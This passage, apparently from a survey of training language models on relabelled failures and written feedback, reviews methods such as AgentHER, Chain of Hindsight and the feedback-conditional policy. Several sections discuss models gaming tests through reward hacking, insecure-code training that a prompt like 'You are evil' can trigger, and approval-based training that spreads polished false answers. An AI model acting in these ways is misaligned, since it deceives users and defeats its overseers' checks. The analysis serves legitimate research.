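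The model also has to apply what it learns to the original request. It learns to write 9 when the instruction asks for a wrong answer, but users want it to stop writing 9 when they ask for a correct one. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes the same weakness in robots that imitate relabelled attempts. Their training never treats a miss as evidence that their actions were unsuitable for the original goal. The contrastive term helps only partly, because it makes 9 less likely under the other examples in the batch, and these include the original request only if the same question comes up again with a correct answer.

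Explicitly contrasting right and wrong answers can greatly improve a model's accuracy. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found a critical phase in training when an extra wrong answer could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra correct one. Plausible near misses helped much more than other wrong answers.

In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) build this kind of contrast into reinforcement learning. They train a model on instructions with several requirements, such as to write a two-paragraph critique, all in capitals, with each paragraph labelled. If an answer meets every requirement except the capitals, their program deletes that requirement and gives the answer a reward of 1 for the shorter instruction. The same answer keeps its reward of 0 for the full instruction, so the pair shows the model which requirement it missed. Unlike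 "Generate a wrong answer", the shortened instruction also describes something worth doing.

On seven tests of instruction-following, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.5% before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with partial credit for each requirement raised this to 58.3%, and adding the replayed failures raised it to 61.9%. Replaying randomly chosen failures gave 60.9%, so most of the benefit of replay did not depend on how the failures were chosen. Scripts checked requirements such as length, but another language model judged style in both training and testing. On one benchmark, direct preference optimisation did better than replay, and replay did not consistently improve results on three tests of general reasoning.

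Asking for bad outputs during training can also help prevent them in ordinary use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) considers training data in which some code cheats by passing only the test supplied with the problem. The method adds a request for such code to the training prompts but not to users' prompts. As in Zhang and colleagues' work, the output stays the same and the instruction changes to fit it, but the aim is to stop the model from cheating when nobody asks it to.

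This can work and still leave the bad behaviour easy to trigger. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The models rarely misbehaved by default, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily triggered the behaviour, and "You write insecure code" did so to some extent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated this kind of training on eight copies of GPT-4.1. The trained copies misbehaved under several system prompts that had no such effect on the original model.

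So learning to fail on request seems most useful when each failure rules out a large share of the possible answers, and when training also contrasts the failure with success at the original task. The model still learns how to fail, which matters little if the failure is a miscount but more if it is malicious behaviour.

### What a wrong verdict teaches

When a person or a model judges the answers, some verdicts will be wrong. If the judge rejects the correct count, 6, the model being trained learns to give the correct count when the instruction asks for a wrong one. If the judge accepts 9, the model learns to miscount when the instruction asks for a correct answer.

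Suppose that a judge is right about each answer 84% of the time, the rate that WebGPT's agreement figures suggested under favourable assumptions, and makes independent mistakes. The quality of the training examples then depends on how good the model already is:

| Model's answers that are correct | Correct answers among those marked correct | Correct answers among those marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
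| 27% | 66% | 7% |
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 90% | 98% | 63% |

Like relabelling, a method that imitates only approved answers would learn from bad answers that the judge approved. But when the judge rejects a good answer, that method loses an example, while relabelling adds a mislabelled one. As the model improves, a larger share of the answers marked wrong are actually good, and when the model is 90% accurate, most of them are. Relabelling with an imperfect judge could therefore help a weak model but harm a strong one.

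Mistakes that all the judges share do the same harm here as in WebGPT's comparisons. If every judge approves the misleading "Yes" about carrots, the model will learn to produce such answers when people ask for correct ones.

Judging is harder when the new instruction has to describe what a failed attempt achieved. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It uses a vision-language model to infer which instruction the robot's movements fulfilled, and limits the model to a constrained judgement instead of a free description of the scene.

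### AgentHER: writing a new task for a failed run

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies relabelling to agents that browse websites or call software tools. These agents' failed runs often contain useful work. For example, an agent that looks for a product under a price limit and finds only more expensive ones has still compared prices soundly.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first classifies each failure, and the program discards runs with serious faults such as invented observations. GPT-4o-mini then lists what the run achieved, using only facts in the record, and writes a task that the run would have completed. It has up to three tries. A separately trained model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the new task with the record, and the program normally keeps the pair only if both models are confident enough. Ding trains the agent on the accepted pairs, both by imitating the run as a response to the new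 task and by direct preference optimisation on comparisons that favour the new task over the original one for the same run.

For WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs by GPT-3.5 on 612 tasks, and tested the trained models on 200 others. The second benchmark, ToolBench, tests the use of software services. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, one of four models in the main comparison:

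| Training | WebArena (%) | ToolBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 44.6 |
| Failed runs with their original tasks | 13.9 | 54.8 |
| Failed runs with a note that the attempt failed | 14.5 | 55.6 |
| Successful runs only | 17.8 | 61.2 |
| Successful runs plus stored workflows (the best rival) | 22.4 | 66.4 |
| AgentHER | 26.5 | 72.6 |

Across the four models, AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points and the best competing method by 3.0 to 6.2. Training on failures with a note that the attempt had failed, which resembles the "wrong answer" instruction, beat training on unlabelled failures by less than a point, so the benefit came from stating what the run had accomplished.

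Some of the improvement did not depend on accurate new tasks. When Ding paired failed runs with random tasks, the success rate on WebArena was 20.4%, higher than with successful runs alone. The extra runs may have given the model practice with web pages and commands. When Ding removed the confidence threshold, 15% of the new tasks were invalid and the success rate was 22.3%.

Relabelling helped least when a run had achieved little. On WebArena, relabelling unfinished runs added 11 points, but relabelling runs that ended in a tool error added only 2. Repeating the process with failures from the newly trained model raised the success rate to 27.9%, and another round raised it to 28.2%. The share of new tasks that passed the checks fell each time, probably because a better agent's remaining failures are harder to reuse.

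Three doctoral students checked a sample of the accepted pairs without seeing the original tasks. They judged 2.9% invalid on WebArena and 4.0% on ToolBench, compared with 5.9% and 7.7% when only one model did the checking. The WebArena figure represents about four errors in 137 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 7%. The students also judged more than a third of the pairs the filter rejected to be valid.

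One of Ding's two published examples looks like an error that both models missed. The original task was to list which of the user's open issues on a software project had not been updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, then filtered them and got eight with recent updates. It reported eight open issues and no old ones, although by these figures three were old. The relabelled task asks for all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with confidence scores of 0.86 and 0.91, because the agent had seen all 11 issues. But the agent's final report mentions only eight, so this example would teach an agent to leave out part of what the user asked for.

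### BREW: trying the new task

Running the agent again on the new task is another way to check whether the agent can do it. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Improving Language Agents through BREW* to build a collection of written advice that an agent can consult, without changing the agent's parameters. One model summarises a failed run and writes a task that matches what the agent did. The agent attempts that task, a grader marks the attempt, and another model draws lessons from it. A failed run mostly yields warnings, while a success at the new task yields advice on what to do.

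About half of the failed runs led to a pass on the new task, but the samples were very small. On OSWorld, a test of using desktop software, the researchers had 20 training tasks and relabelled about ten failed runs. A pass also doesn't prove that the original run had accomplished the new task, because the agent may do something different the second time. Kirtania and colleagues see this variation as an advantage because it produces new material to learn from.

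With their best search method, relabelling improved results on new tasks in every setting:

| Success rate (%) | No written advice | Advice without relabelling | Advice with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, with o3 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| OSWorld, with GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 56.6 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3 | 46.8 | 48.5 |

Writing the advice took about 40% more model calls with relabelling, so some of the improvement may come from the additional runs. On the original training tasks, relabelling raised accuracy from 78% to 84% on OSWorld but lowered it from 78% to 73% on τ²-Bench and from 83% to 77% on SpreadsheetBench. Since performance on new tasks still improved, the advice may have become less specific to the tasks it came from.

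## Chain of Hindsight: training on answers together with their verdicts

To relabel a failed answer, someone has to find an instruction that the answer does fulfil. Feedback conditioning avoids this step by keeping the original question and adding a verdict beside the answer. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put two answers to the same question into one training example, each with its own verdict. They wanted a model to learn from both the answers people rejected and those people preferred, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

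### Building a training sequence

The data came from three sets of human comparisons: the WebGPT comparisons that OpenAI released, the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), in which labellers chose between two versions of a conversation with a chatbot.

Suppose a WebGPT labeller compared two answers about why the sky is blue and preferred the one about scattering. A program turns this comparison into a single line of text: "Why is the sky blue? Bad: The sky reflects the sea. Good: Air scatters blue light more than red." The model reads the whole line, but only some of its tokens count towards the loss:

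| Part of the sequence | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why is the sky blue? | No |
| Verdict | Bad: | No |
| Rejected answer | The sky reflects the sea. | Yes |
| Verdict | Good: | No |
| Preferred answer | Air scatters blue light more than red. | Yes |

In symbols, the loss is

loss = −Σᵢ mᵢ · log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

where mᵢ is 1 for a token in an answer and 0 for any other token. Liu and colleagues leave out the verdicts because training the model to predict them made it worse at writing answers.

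When the model predicts the scattering answer, its context includes the sea answer and both verdicts, so it can learn what made one answer better than the other. The sea answer also counts towards the loss, so the model learns to give it, but only after the word "Bad". Similarly, Hindsight Instruction Relabelling teaches a model to miscount when the instruction asks for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues describe the latter method as a chain with only one answer.

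The Chain of Hindsight paper is inconsistent about which answers count toward the training loss. The formula includes both answers, and the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (2023) also describes a loss on the model's output tokens. But according to another sentence in the paper, the loss is averaged over only the last answer in the sequence. The difference matters because, in ordinary use, the word "Good" comes straight after the question. If only the last answer counted, the model would never have been trained to write a good answer without a bad one before it.

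The program varies the wording of the verdicts by picking a template at random for each example, such as "a bad summary is" paired with "a better summary is", or "you are an unhelpful assistant" paired with "you are a helpful assistant". Most templates come in two versions, one with the preferred answer first and one with it last. One template in the published list attaches "bad" to the preferred answer and "good" to the rejected one. This is probably a misprint, but if the training code included it, some examples reversed the labellers' verdicts.

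Putting two answers in one sequence also lets the model predict much of the second by copying the first, because the answers are often similar, especially in HH. To discourage copying, Liu and colleagues hid a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. Copying still works for most of the text but is less reliable. They also mixed in ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection, to preserve the model's general abilities.

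After training, a program adds a positive verdict such as "Good" to the user's question, and the model writes an answer without being given a bad one first.

The model can also start from its own earlier answer. In one test, the researchers asked for a summary and then twice asked for a better one. The summaries from Chain of Hindsight improved, while those from a model trained with RLHF did not. This test suits Chain of Hindsight because the method trains on text in which a better answer follows a worse one.

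### More words, but no more information

A program produced the verdicts by filling in the templates from ratings, so they hold no more information than the labeller's choice, even though they look like written feedback. The longer wording can even be misleading, as when a labeller rejects a conversation because it was unhelpful and the verdict reads "you are a disrespectful and biased assistant".

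Richer wording could still help a model that already knows from pretraining what the words mean. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a version with only the binary labels and asked people to compare its summaries with those of the full version. In the paper's table, labellers preferred the full version 15.1% of the time and the binary version 10.6%, with ties in the other 74.3%. The paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6% instead. Counting ties as half, the full version won 52% of the time by the table and 51% by the text.

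The binary version also did nearly as well as the full version against RLHF. Labellers preferred its summaries 42.4% of the time and RLHF's 32.1%, compared with 45.3% and 30.8% for the full version. Most of the method's benefit therefore came from marking answers as good or bad, with little from the templates.

### The tests with 75 labellers

For the main tests, the researchers hired 75 people with good English to compare outputs in pairs. The labellers judged summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage, and conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness. The base models were GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and models from the OPT family.

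Besides RLHF, the researchers compared Chain of Hindsight with three kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred answers. Conditional fine-tuning trained on one answer at a time, with a label for its verdict. Unlikelihood training imitated the preferred answers and also pushed down the probability of the rejected ones. The table averages the results over the qualities that labellers judged, and gives the percentage of comparisons that each side won:

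| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries: won | Lost | Tied | Dialogue: won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 49.5 | 15.2 | 35.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.0 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 39.4 | 19.1 | 41.5 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 36.8 | 22.1 | 41.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 61.7 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 56.0 | 13.9 | 30.0 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 24.0 | 36.9 | 23.4 | 39.8 |

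Chain of Hindsight won about 57% of comparisons with RLHF on both tasks, counting ties as half a win. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

The RLHF model may have been a weak baseline. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight beat it by 14.5 points, almost as much as it beat supervised fine-tuning (15.8) and slightly more than it beat conditional fine-tuning (12.7). By this indirect measure, RLHF hardly improved on supervised fine-tuning, although Stiennon and colleagues had found a clear improvement on the same kind of task. Liu and colleagues write that they tuned the RLHF settings for the best possible results, but PPO is hard to tune, and their model may still have performed well below what RLHF can achieve.

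Chain of Hindsight's lead over RLHF also varied with the quality being judged. It was smallest on accuracy, where labellers preferred Chain of Hindsight 38.7% of the time and RLHF 31.8%, and largest on coverage, at 49.2% and 28.9%. Longer summaries tend to cover more, and in three of the four pairs of GPT-J summaries that the paper prints from before and after training, the trained model's summary is longer. The fourth pair shows an improvement unrelated to length. The untrained model added a moral about life's unpredictability to its summary of a post about a burglary, while the trained model kept to the events.

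For the dialogue test, the researchers took existing conversations that labellers had liked, kept the human messages, and replaced each of the chatbot's messages with one from the model under test. This is cheaper than having people talk to the models, but the human messages were replies to a different chatbot. For example, if the original chatbot suggested a soup and the person asked whether it would freeze well, the question makes no sense when the new model suggests a salad. Every model faced the same problem, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't measure how well a model responds to someone who is reacting to its own answers.

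On the summarisation benchmark, the smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with supervised fine-tuning, while larger models did better with it than with any other method. Chain of Hindsight depends on a model's ability to connect a verdict with the text beside it, which small models may lack.

Training did not damage general abilities. On 22 standard language tasks, the average score rose from 40.6% to 41.0% with no worked examples in the prompt, and by about the same amount when the prompt included some. None of the tests covered WebGPT's task of answering questions at length, even though WebGPT's comparisons were part of the training data.

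### Later comparisons with direct preference optimisation

Other researchers got less impressive results. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, trained LLaMA-7B on HH with several methods, including one of their own called PRO. A reward model that had played no part in training then scored the answers:

| Method | Average score | Score on the harmlessness questions |
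|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 38.9 | 51.2 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.8 | 56.0 |
| RLHF | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 63.0 |

Chain of Hindsight came last among the trained models, and on harmlessness it scored below the untrained one, though labellers in the earlier dialogue test had preferred its answers to RLHF's for harmlessness by 40.3% to 20.9%. It scored highest on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, so it had learned to write like the examples without improving its reward model score much. When Song and colleagues added a ChatGPT answer to every comparison, its average rose to 55.6, but direct preference optimisation reached 64.1.

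These results also have weaknesses. A reward model gave the scores, and the researchers had more reason to tune their own method, PRO, than the competing methods. RLHF again barely improved on supervised fine-tuning. But direct preference optimisation, which was also competing with PRO, easily beat Chain of Hindsight.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested conditional fine-tuning, the version with one answer and one label, on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the answers used as targets for supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation did at least as well as conditional fine-tuning at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning. This is only indirect evidence about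 Chain of Hindsight, which had beaten conditional fine-tuning in its own human tests, but it suggests that increasing model size alone does not make up for the weakness of conditioning on a label.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that a bare verdict can be enough. They ran a simplified form of PPO with no reward model, giving every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. It matched direct preference optimisation on every model except the largest. Their own method, KTO, also needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and it matched or exceeded direct preference optimisation on every model. The more likely reason conditional training fell behind is therefore how it uses rejected answers, not the lack of detail in a verdict. The other methods directly lower a rejected answer's probability for the original question, while conditional training raises its probability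 after "Bad" and relies on generalisation to make it less likely after "Good".

### What conditioning on "good" optimises

Feedback conditioning has no explicit reward, but it is possible to work out which reward it implicitly maximises. Suppose the starting model π_ref writes the answers and a labeller marks each one good or bad. By Bayes' rule, the share of each answer among those marked good is

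π(answer | good) = π_ref(answer) · P(good | answer) / P(good)

Here P(good | answer) is the chance that a labeller approves that answer, and P(good) is the average approval rate over all the model's answers. A model that fits the training data perfectly will write answers in these proportions when its prompt contains "Good".

The best model under a KL penalty has the form π_ref(answer) · exp(r/β) / Z. If the reward r is log P(good | answer) and β is 1, then exp(r/β) is P(good | answer) and Z is P(good), so the formula equals P(answer | good) by Bayes' rule. A model trained perfectly on verdicts and asked for a good answer therefore behaves like one trained by reinforcement learning to win approval under a KL penalty. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for feedback in any wording.

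*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that, under idealised assumptions, its method for learning from users' replies implicitly maximises the reward of the user who replied.

Unlike a reward model's score, this reward has a maximum of zero, which an answer reaches only if everyone approves of it. Doubling an answer's approval rate adds log 2, or 0.69, whether the rate rises from 40% to 80% or from 1% to 2%.

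One round of conditioning is also a mild form of optimisation. Since P(good | answer) is at most 1, conditioning on a good verdict can multiply an answer's probability by at most 1/P(good). If the verdicts come from comparisons between two answers by the same model, half of the answers win, so even an answer that always wins only doubles in probability. This is equivalent to having a labeller pick the better of two samples, whereas WebGPT's best-of-64 could multiply an answer's probability by up to 64.

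Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone has the same target, because it also learns the proportions in which the winners occur. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the rejected answers would make no difference to what the model writes after "Good". Any advantage of Chain of Hindsight over supervised fine-tuning must therefore come from the contrast with rejected answers, which may help the model learn which features matter when data are limited. Direct preference optimisation is not limited to this target, because developers can choose a smaller β and move the model further. This may explain part of its lead.

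The formula's derivation covers only the case where "Good" directly follows the question, as it does in ordinary use. When a rejected answer comes first in a Chain of Hindsight sequence, "Good" means better than that particular answer.

### A false answer that people approve

The formula includes whether labellers approve of an answer, but not whether the answer is true. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. It gives a true but plain answer 70% of the time, and labellers approve that answer 40% of the time. It gives a false but polished answer the other 30% of the time, and labellers approve that one 80% of the time.

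Among the approved answers, the true one has a weight of 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 and the false one has a weight of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The false answer's share is therefore 0.24/(0.28 + 0.24), or about 46%. If the new model writes more answers, labellers approve them at the same rates, and training repeats, the false answer's share rises to about 63%.

| Rounds of training | True answer | False answer | Average approval |
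|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 52% |
| 1 | 54% | 46% | 58% |
| 2 | 37% | 63% | 65% |
| 3 | 23% | 77% | 71% |
| 5 | 7% | 93% | 77% |

Each round doubles the odds of the false answer, because labellers approve it twice as often. After k rounds, the formula multiplies each answer's original probability by its approval rate to the power of k. A single round of KL-penalised training with β = 1/k gives the same result, so repeating the process amounts to weakening the penalty. The approval rate also rises each round, so tracking it alone would not reveal the problem.

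The change is also too small to serve as a warning. The first round moves the model by only 0.06 nats, compared with about 12 for WebGPT's reinforcement learning.

Better-informed labellers would reverse the result. If they approved the true answer 70% of the time and the false one 10%, the false answer's share would fall from 30% to about 6% in one round. The average approval before training would be 52%, as in the first case. A developer therefore can't tell from the approval rate alone which kind of labeller they have, and needs someone to check the answers independently.

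### The feedback-conditional policy

In 2025, Luo and colleagues revisited the idea, replacing templated feedback with free-form text. They argue that a score discards too much information. A correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos might both get 0.8, although they need different improvements. Their model, the feedback-conditional policy, writes an answer to fit a given comment. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) groups this policy with Chain of Hindsight and Hindsight Instruction Relabelling because all three treat the feedback as a goal for the answer to meet.

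In the offline stage, the starting model answers a set of questions, and a feedback provider comments on the answers. A program puts each comment in front of its question, between two markers, and the model trains to predict the answer. The ideal result follows the same rule as before:

π(answer | comment) ∝ π_ref(answer) · P(comment | answer)

Using reinforcement learning to reach this target would require the exact probability that a reviewer would write a given comment, which nobody can compute for a person. Supervised training needs only examples of comments. Reinforcement learning minimises the KL divergence KL(π ‖ target), while supervised training minimises KL(target ‖ π). Both are zero when the model matches the target exactly. When it can't, the two methods can produce different models, because reinforcement learning mainly penalises answers that are improbable under the target,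 while supervised training mainly penalises leaving out answers that the target includes.

In the online stage, called bootstrapping, the program takes a positive comment from a stored pool and puts it before a question, and the model writes an answer to match. The feedback provider then writes a new comment on the answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with the new comment instead of the original one. If the model was asked for a correct and clear solution but the provider calls the answer incoherent, the model trains on it as an example of an incoherent answer. This is hindsight relabelling with comments as the goals. Each round also starts from the model's answers to positive requests, so in the ideal case the approval rates multiply from round to round, as they did in the example of the false answer.

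Luo and colleagues also hope that a model can combine comments. If it has seen some code that reviewers called correct but slow and some that they called fast but wrong, it might write code that is both correct and fast. They compare this to an image generator that draws a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. The formula covers only comments that the starting model's answers have some chance of receiving, so it doesn't guarantee this. In the experiments, the positive comments came from feedback on other answers, so the model had already seen each comment, though perhaps not with that question.

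### Who wrote the comments

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the feedback in the experiments. It played both an ordinary user and a professional reviewer, and scored each answer from 0 to 10. The main experiments used the reviewer's comments. A typical positive comment called an answer "Correct and clear" and praised its reasoning.

GPT-5-nano was instructed to describe the answer in general terms, without mentioning where the answer went wrong or how it could improve. Its comments are therefore closer to detailed verdicts than to critiques. Unlike a single score, they can separate correctness from clarity and length.

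GPT-5-nano also had the correct final answer to each question, so that its comments on correctness would be reliable. For the offline stage, the researchers had the model write eight answers to each question. They discarded questions on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong, then chose one right and one wrong answer to each remaining question for comment. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments belonged in the positive pool. The training itself never used a score as a reward, but the researchers selected its data using both scores and known answers, although they describe their method as working without verifiers or data filtering.

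### Results against rejection fine-tuning and GRPO

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on mathematics and general reasoning. They compared their method with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only correct answers, and with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm also used to train DR Tulu. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average. Here the scores came from GPT-5-nano, so GRPO and their method learned from the same judge.

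| Average accuracy (%) | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline results roughly match the derivation. If reviewers call an answer correct exactly when it is correct, conditioning on "correct" has the same target as rejection fine-tuning. Rejection fine-tuning did slightly better, which Luo and colleagues attribute to noise in the comments that their method trains on but filtering removes.

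With the online stage, the new method matched the best alternative on both sets of tests, leading by only 0.3 points on each. It also benefited from a choice of settings. It averaged 35.3% on mathematics with the default settings of the researchers' follow-up experiments, and 38.7% with larger batches of questions and four updates per batch instead of one. The results support the claim that conditioning can rival reinforcement learning on these tasks, but not that it is better.

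Training on comments in the style of an ordinary user raised the average from the untrained model's 27.0% to 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for the reviewer's comments. The user-style comments helped even though they often expressed only satisfaction or confusion. This is encouraging for learning from real users, but GPT-5-nano wrote these comments too, with the right answer available, whereas real users often don't know when a solution is wrong.

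The model did learn to follow the comments. Luo and colleagues tested the offline version on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with four different comments in the prompt:

| Comment in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Answers containing code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5 | 22.7 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1 | 55.6 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1 | 46.3 |
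| Correct and clear, with unnecessary code | 53.9 | 74.3 |

Before this training, the model scored 63.8% on these problems. It therefore improved when the prompt asked for good answers, even though it had also trained on bad ones. Training on bad answers also let it give wrong answers on request, as Hindsight Instruction Relabelling does. The model responds to a comment as a whole. In the last two rows, both comments call the answer correct, but accuracy was lower when the rest of the comment described a fault, perhaps because answers with that fault had more often been wrong.

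### Whether conditioning prevents reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score measures quality. Luo and colleagues claim that their method, the feedback-conditional policy, avoids the reward hacking often seen when models are trained on scores. Their evidence is that GRPO and the feedback-conditional policy reached similar accuracy on mathematics, while GPT-5-nano's scores rose higher for GRPO's answers. They infer that GRPO was partly learning to raise GPT-5-nano's scores without becoming more accurate.

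This may be right, but the higher scores have other possible explanations. GPT-5-nano's score also covered clarity, completeness and rigour, so GRPO's answers may have been better in ways that a test of final answers doesn't measure. The feedback-conditional policy may also have shown less hacking only because it had optimised less. Gao and colleagues' curves show that one model can look safer than another just because training has optimised it less for the judge's score. A fairer comparison would measure both methods' accuracy at the same score.

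The derivation also gives little reason to expect the policy to resist a reviewer's mistakes. The ideal feedback-conditional policy maximises the log-probability that the reviewer will write a favourable comment, subject to a KL penalty. If the reviewer calls a polished false answer "accurate" twice as often as a plain true one, each round of training doubles the odds of the false answer relative to the true one. Prompting the policy for an accurate answer therefore means requesting one that the reviewer would describe as accurate.

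Conditioning does offer some protection against a different kind of error, in which a reward model gives an unfamiliar answer an absurdly high score and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce it. Under conditioning, the reward never rises above zero, and a single round can't raise an answer's probability above its original probability divided by the comment's average frequency. Supervised training also keeps the model close to answers it has written and a reviewer has read. These limits slow the exploitation of a flawed judge, but repeated rounds weaken them.

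The experiments were very unlikely to reveal the more serious problem, because the judge, GPT-5-nano, had the correct answers and was hard to fool about correctness. A stronger test would withhold the answer key from the judge and measure how often it praised false answers as training went on. Tayal and colleagues warn that models which learn directly from written feedback may come to follow it even when it is wrong.

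Luo and colleagues found that the online stage can amplify a preference until it does harm. Some of the positive comments praised answers for being concise, so the model wrote shorter ones. The reviewer approved of their brevity, and training on them made the next answers shorter still, although difficult mathematics often needs long working. The training also became unstable. When the researchers removed comments about length from the requests, the answers grew steadily longer.

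## Learning from written critiques: revised answers and self-distillation

A critique names particular mistakes in an answer, suggests repairs, or both, unlike the comments that trained the feedback-conditional policy, which did neither. To learn from a critique, a model has to turn a remark such as "you left out why she quit" into changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. One way is to have a model rewrite the answer and then train on the new version. Another is to keep the old answer and use the critique to work out which of its tokens should become less likely.

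### Training on the revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call the first approach imitation learning from language feedback. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. A model writes a summary, and a labeller describes its most important shortcoming in their own words. The model then uses the post, the summary and the critique to write five revisions. A language model picks the revision that best uses the critique, and the researchers fine-tune a model to write that revision from the post alone. They leave the critique out of the training example because users want a good summary without having to criticise a bad one first.

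To pick a revision, the researchers ask the language model whether each candidate incorporates the feedback and compare its probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No". They average the result over five wordings of the question because the wording affects the answer.

Revising text as instructed was hard for the models of the time. In a preliminary test, models had to delete up to three named words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive words. The original GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time with 175 billion parameters, but only 8.2% with 6.7 billion. The researchers therefore used only the largest models. They used FeedME, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to write and revise the summaries. They fine-tuned the original GPT-3 because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for FeedME.

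### How the target reduces to ordinary fine-tuning

Scheurer and colleagues start from an ideal distribution of summaries, in which better ones are more probable:

p*(summary) ∝ exp(β · R(summary))

The reward R is the quality of the summary. Here β multiplies R, so a larger β means stronger optimisation, whereas in a KL penalty a larger β means weaker optimisation. The aim is to minimise KL(p* ‖ π), which amounts to fine-tuning the model on samples from p*.

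Nobody can sample from p* directly, so the researchers sample from q, the distribution that their procedure of drafting, criticising and revising produces. In principle they could correct for the difference by weighting each sample by p*/q, so that a good summary which the procedure rarely produces would count for more.

Three assumptions remove these weights. Since the researchers can't calculate q, they treat it as the same for every revision, on the grounds that human feedback makes all the revisions good. They replace R with the score for incorporating the critique. Finally, they let β go to infinity. Suppose there are three revisions with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. At β = 1 their weights are 41%, 31% and 28%, and at β = 10 the first already has 94%. In the limit it has all the weight, and the loss is that of ordinary fine-tuning on one example:

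loss = −log π(best revision | post)

An infinite β, taken literally, would also put all of p*'s probability on the single highest-scoring text. This doesn't happen in practice because the choice is only among five revisions. The second assumption, that a summary is good if it follows the critique, causes more trouble.

### What the critiques added

The researchers hired experienced labellers through Surge AI to criticise 5,000 summaries. For each post, the same labeller also compared two other summaries and wrote an ideal one. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000. People then ranked the models' summaries of 698 new posts against human-written ones:

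| Model | Wins against human summaries |
|---|---|
| FeedME, without further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions, with best-of-64 | 50.8% (separate evaluation) |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the lead of the revisions over the human summaries could easily be due to chance. Training GPT-3 on the unrevised drafts, which involved no critiques, also produced more than half of the gain over FeedME. Still, training on revisions did at least as well as training on human summaries, even though people rated the human summaries themselves more highly. Scheurer and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-3 can imitate model-written text more closely.

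For the last row, a reward model trained on the labellers' comparisons chose the best of 64 summaries. That evaluation used different competing summaries, so 50.8% isn't directly comparable with the figures above it. When the same reward model chose among 64 summaries from FeedME, the result beat every fine-tuned model used without the reward model. The critiques and the comparisons seem to have taught different things, but the comparisons improved the summaries more, with 64 times as much computing power used to produce each answer.

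The clearest evidence that critiques help comes from the revisions:

| | Preferred to the first draft | Fixed the main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without seeing the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revised with the critique, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revised with the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

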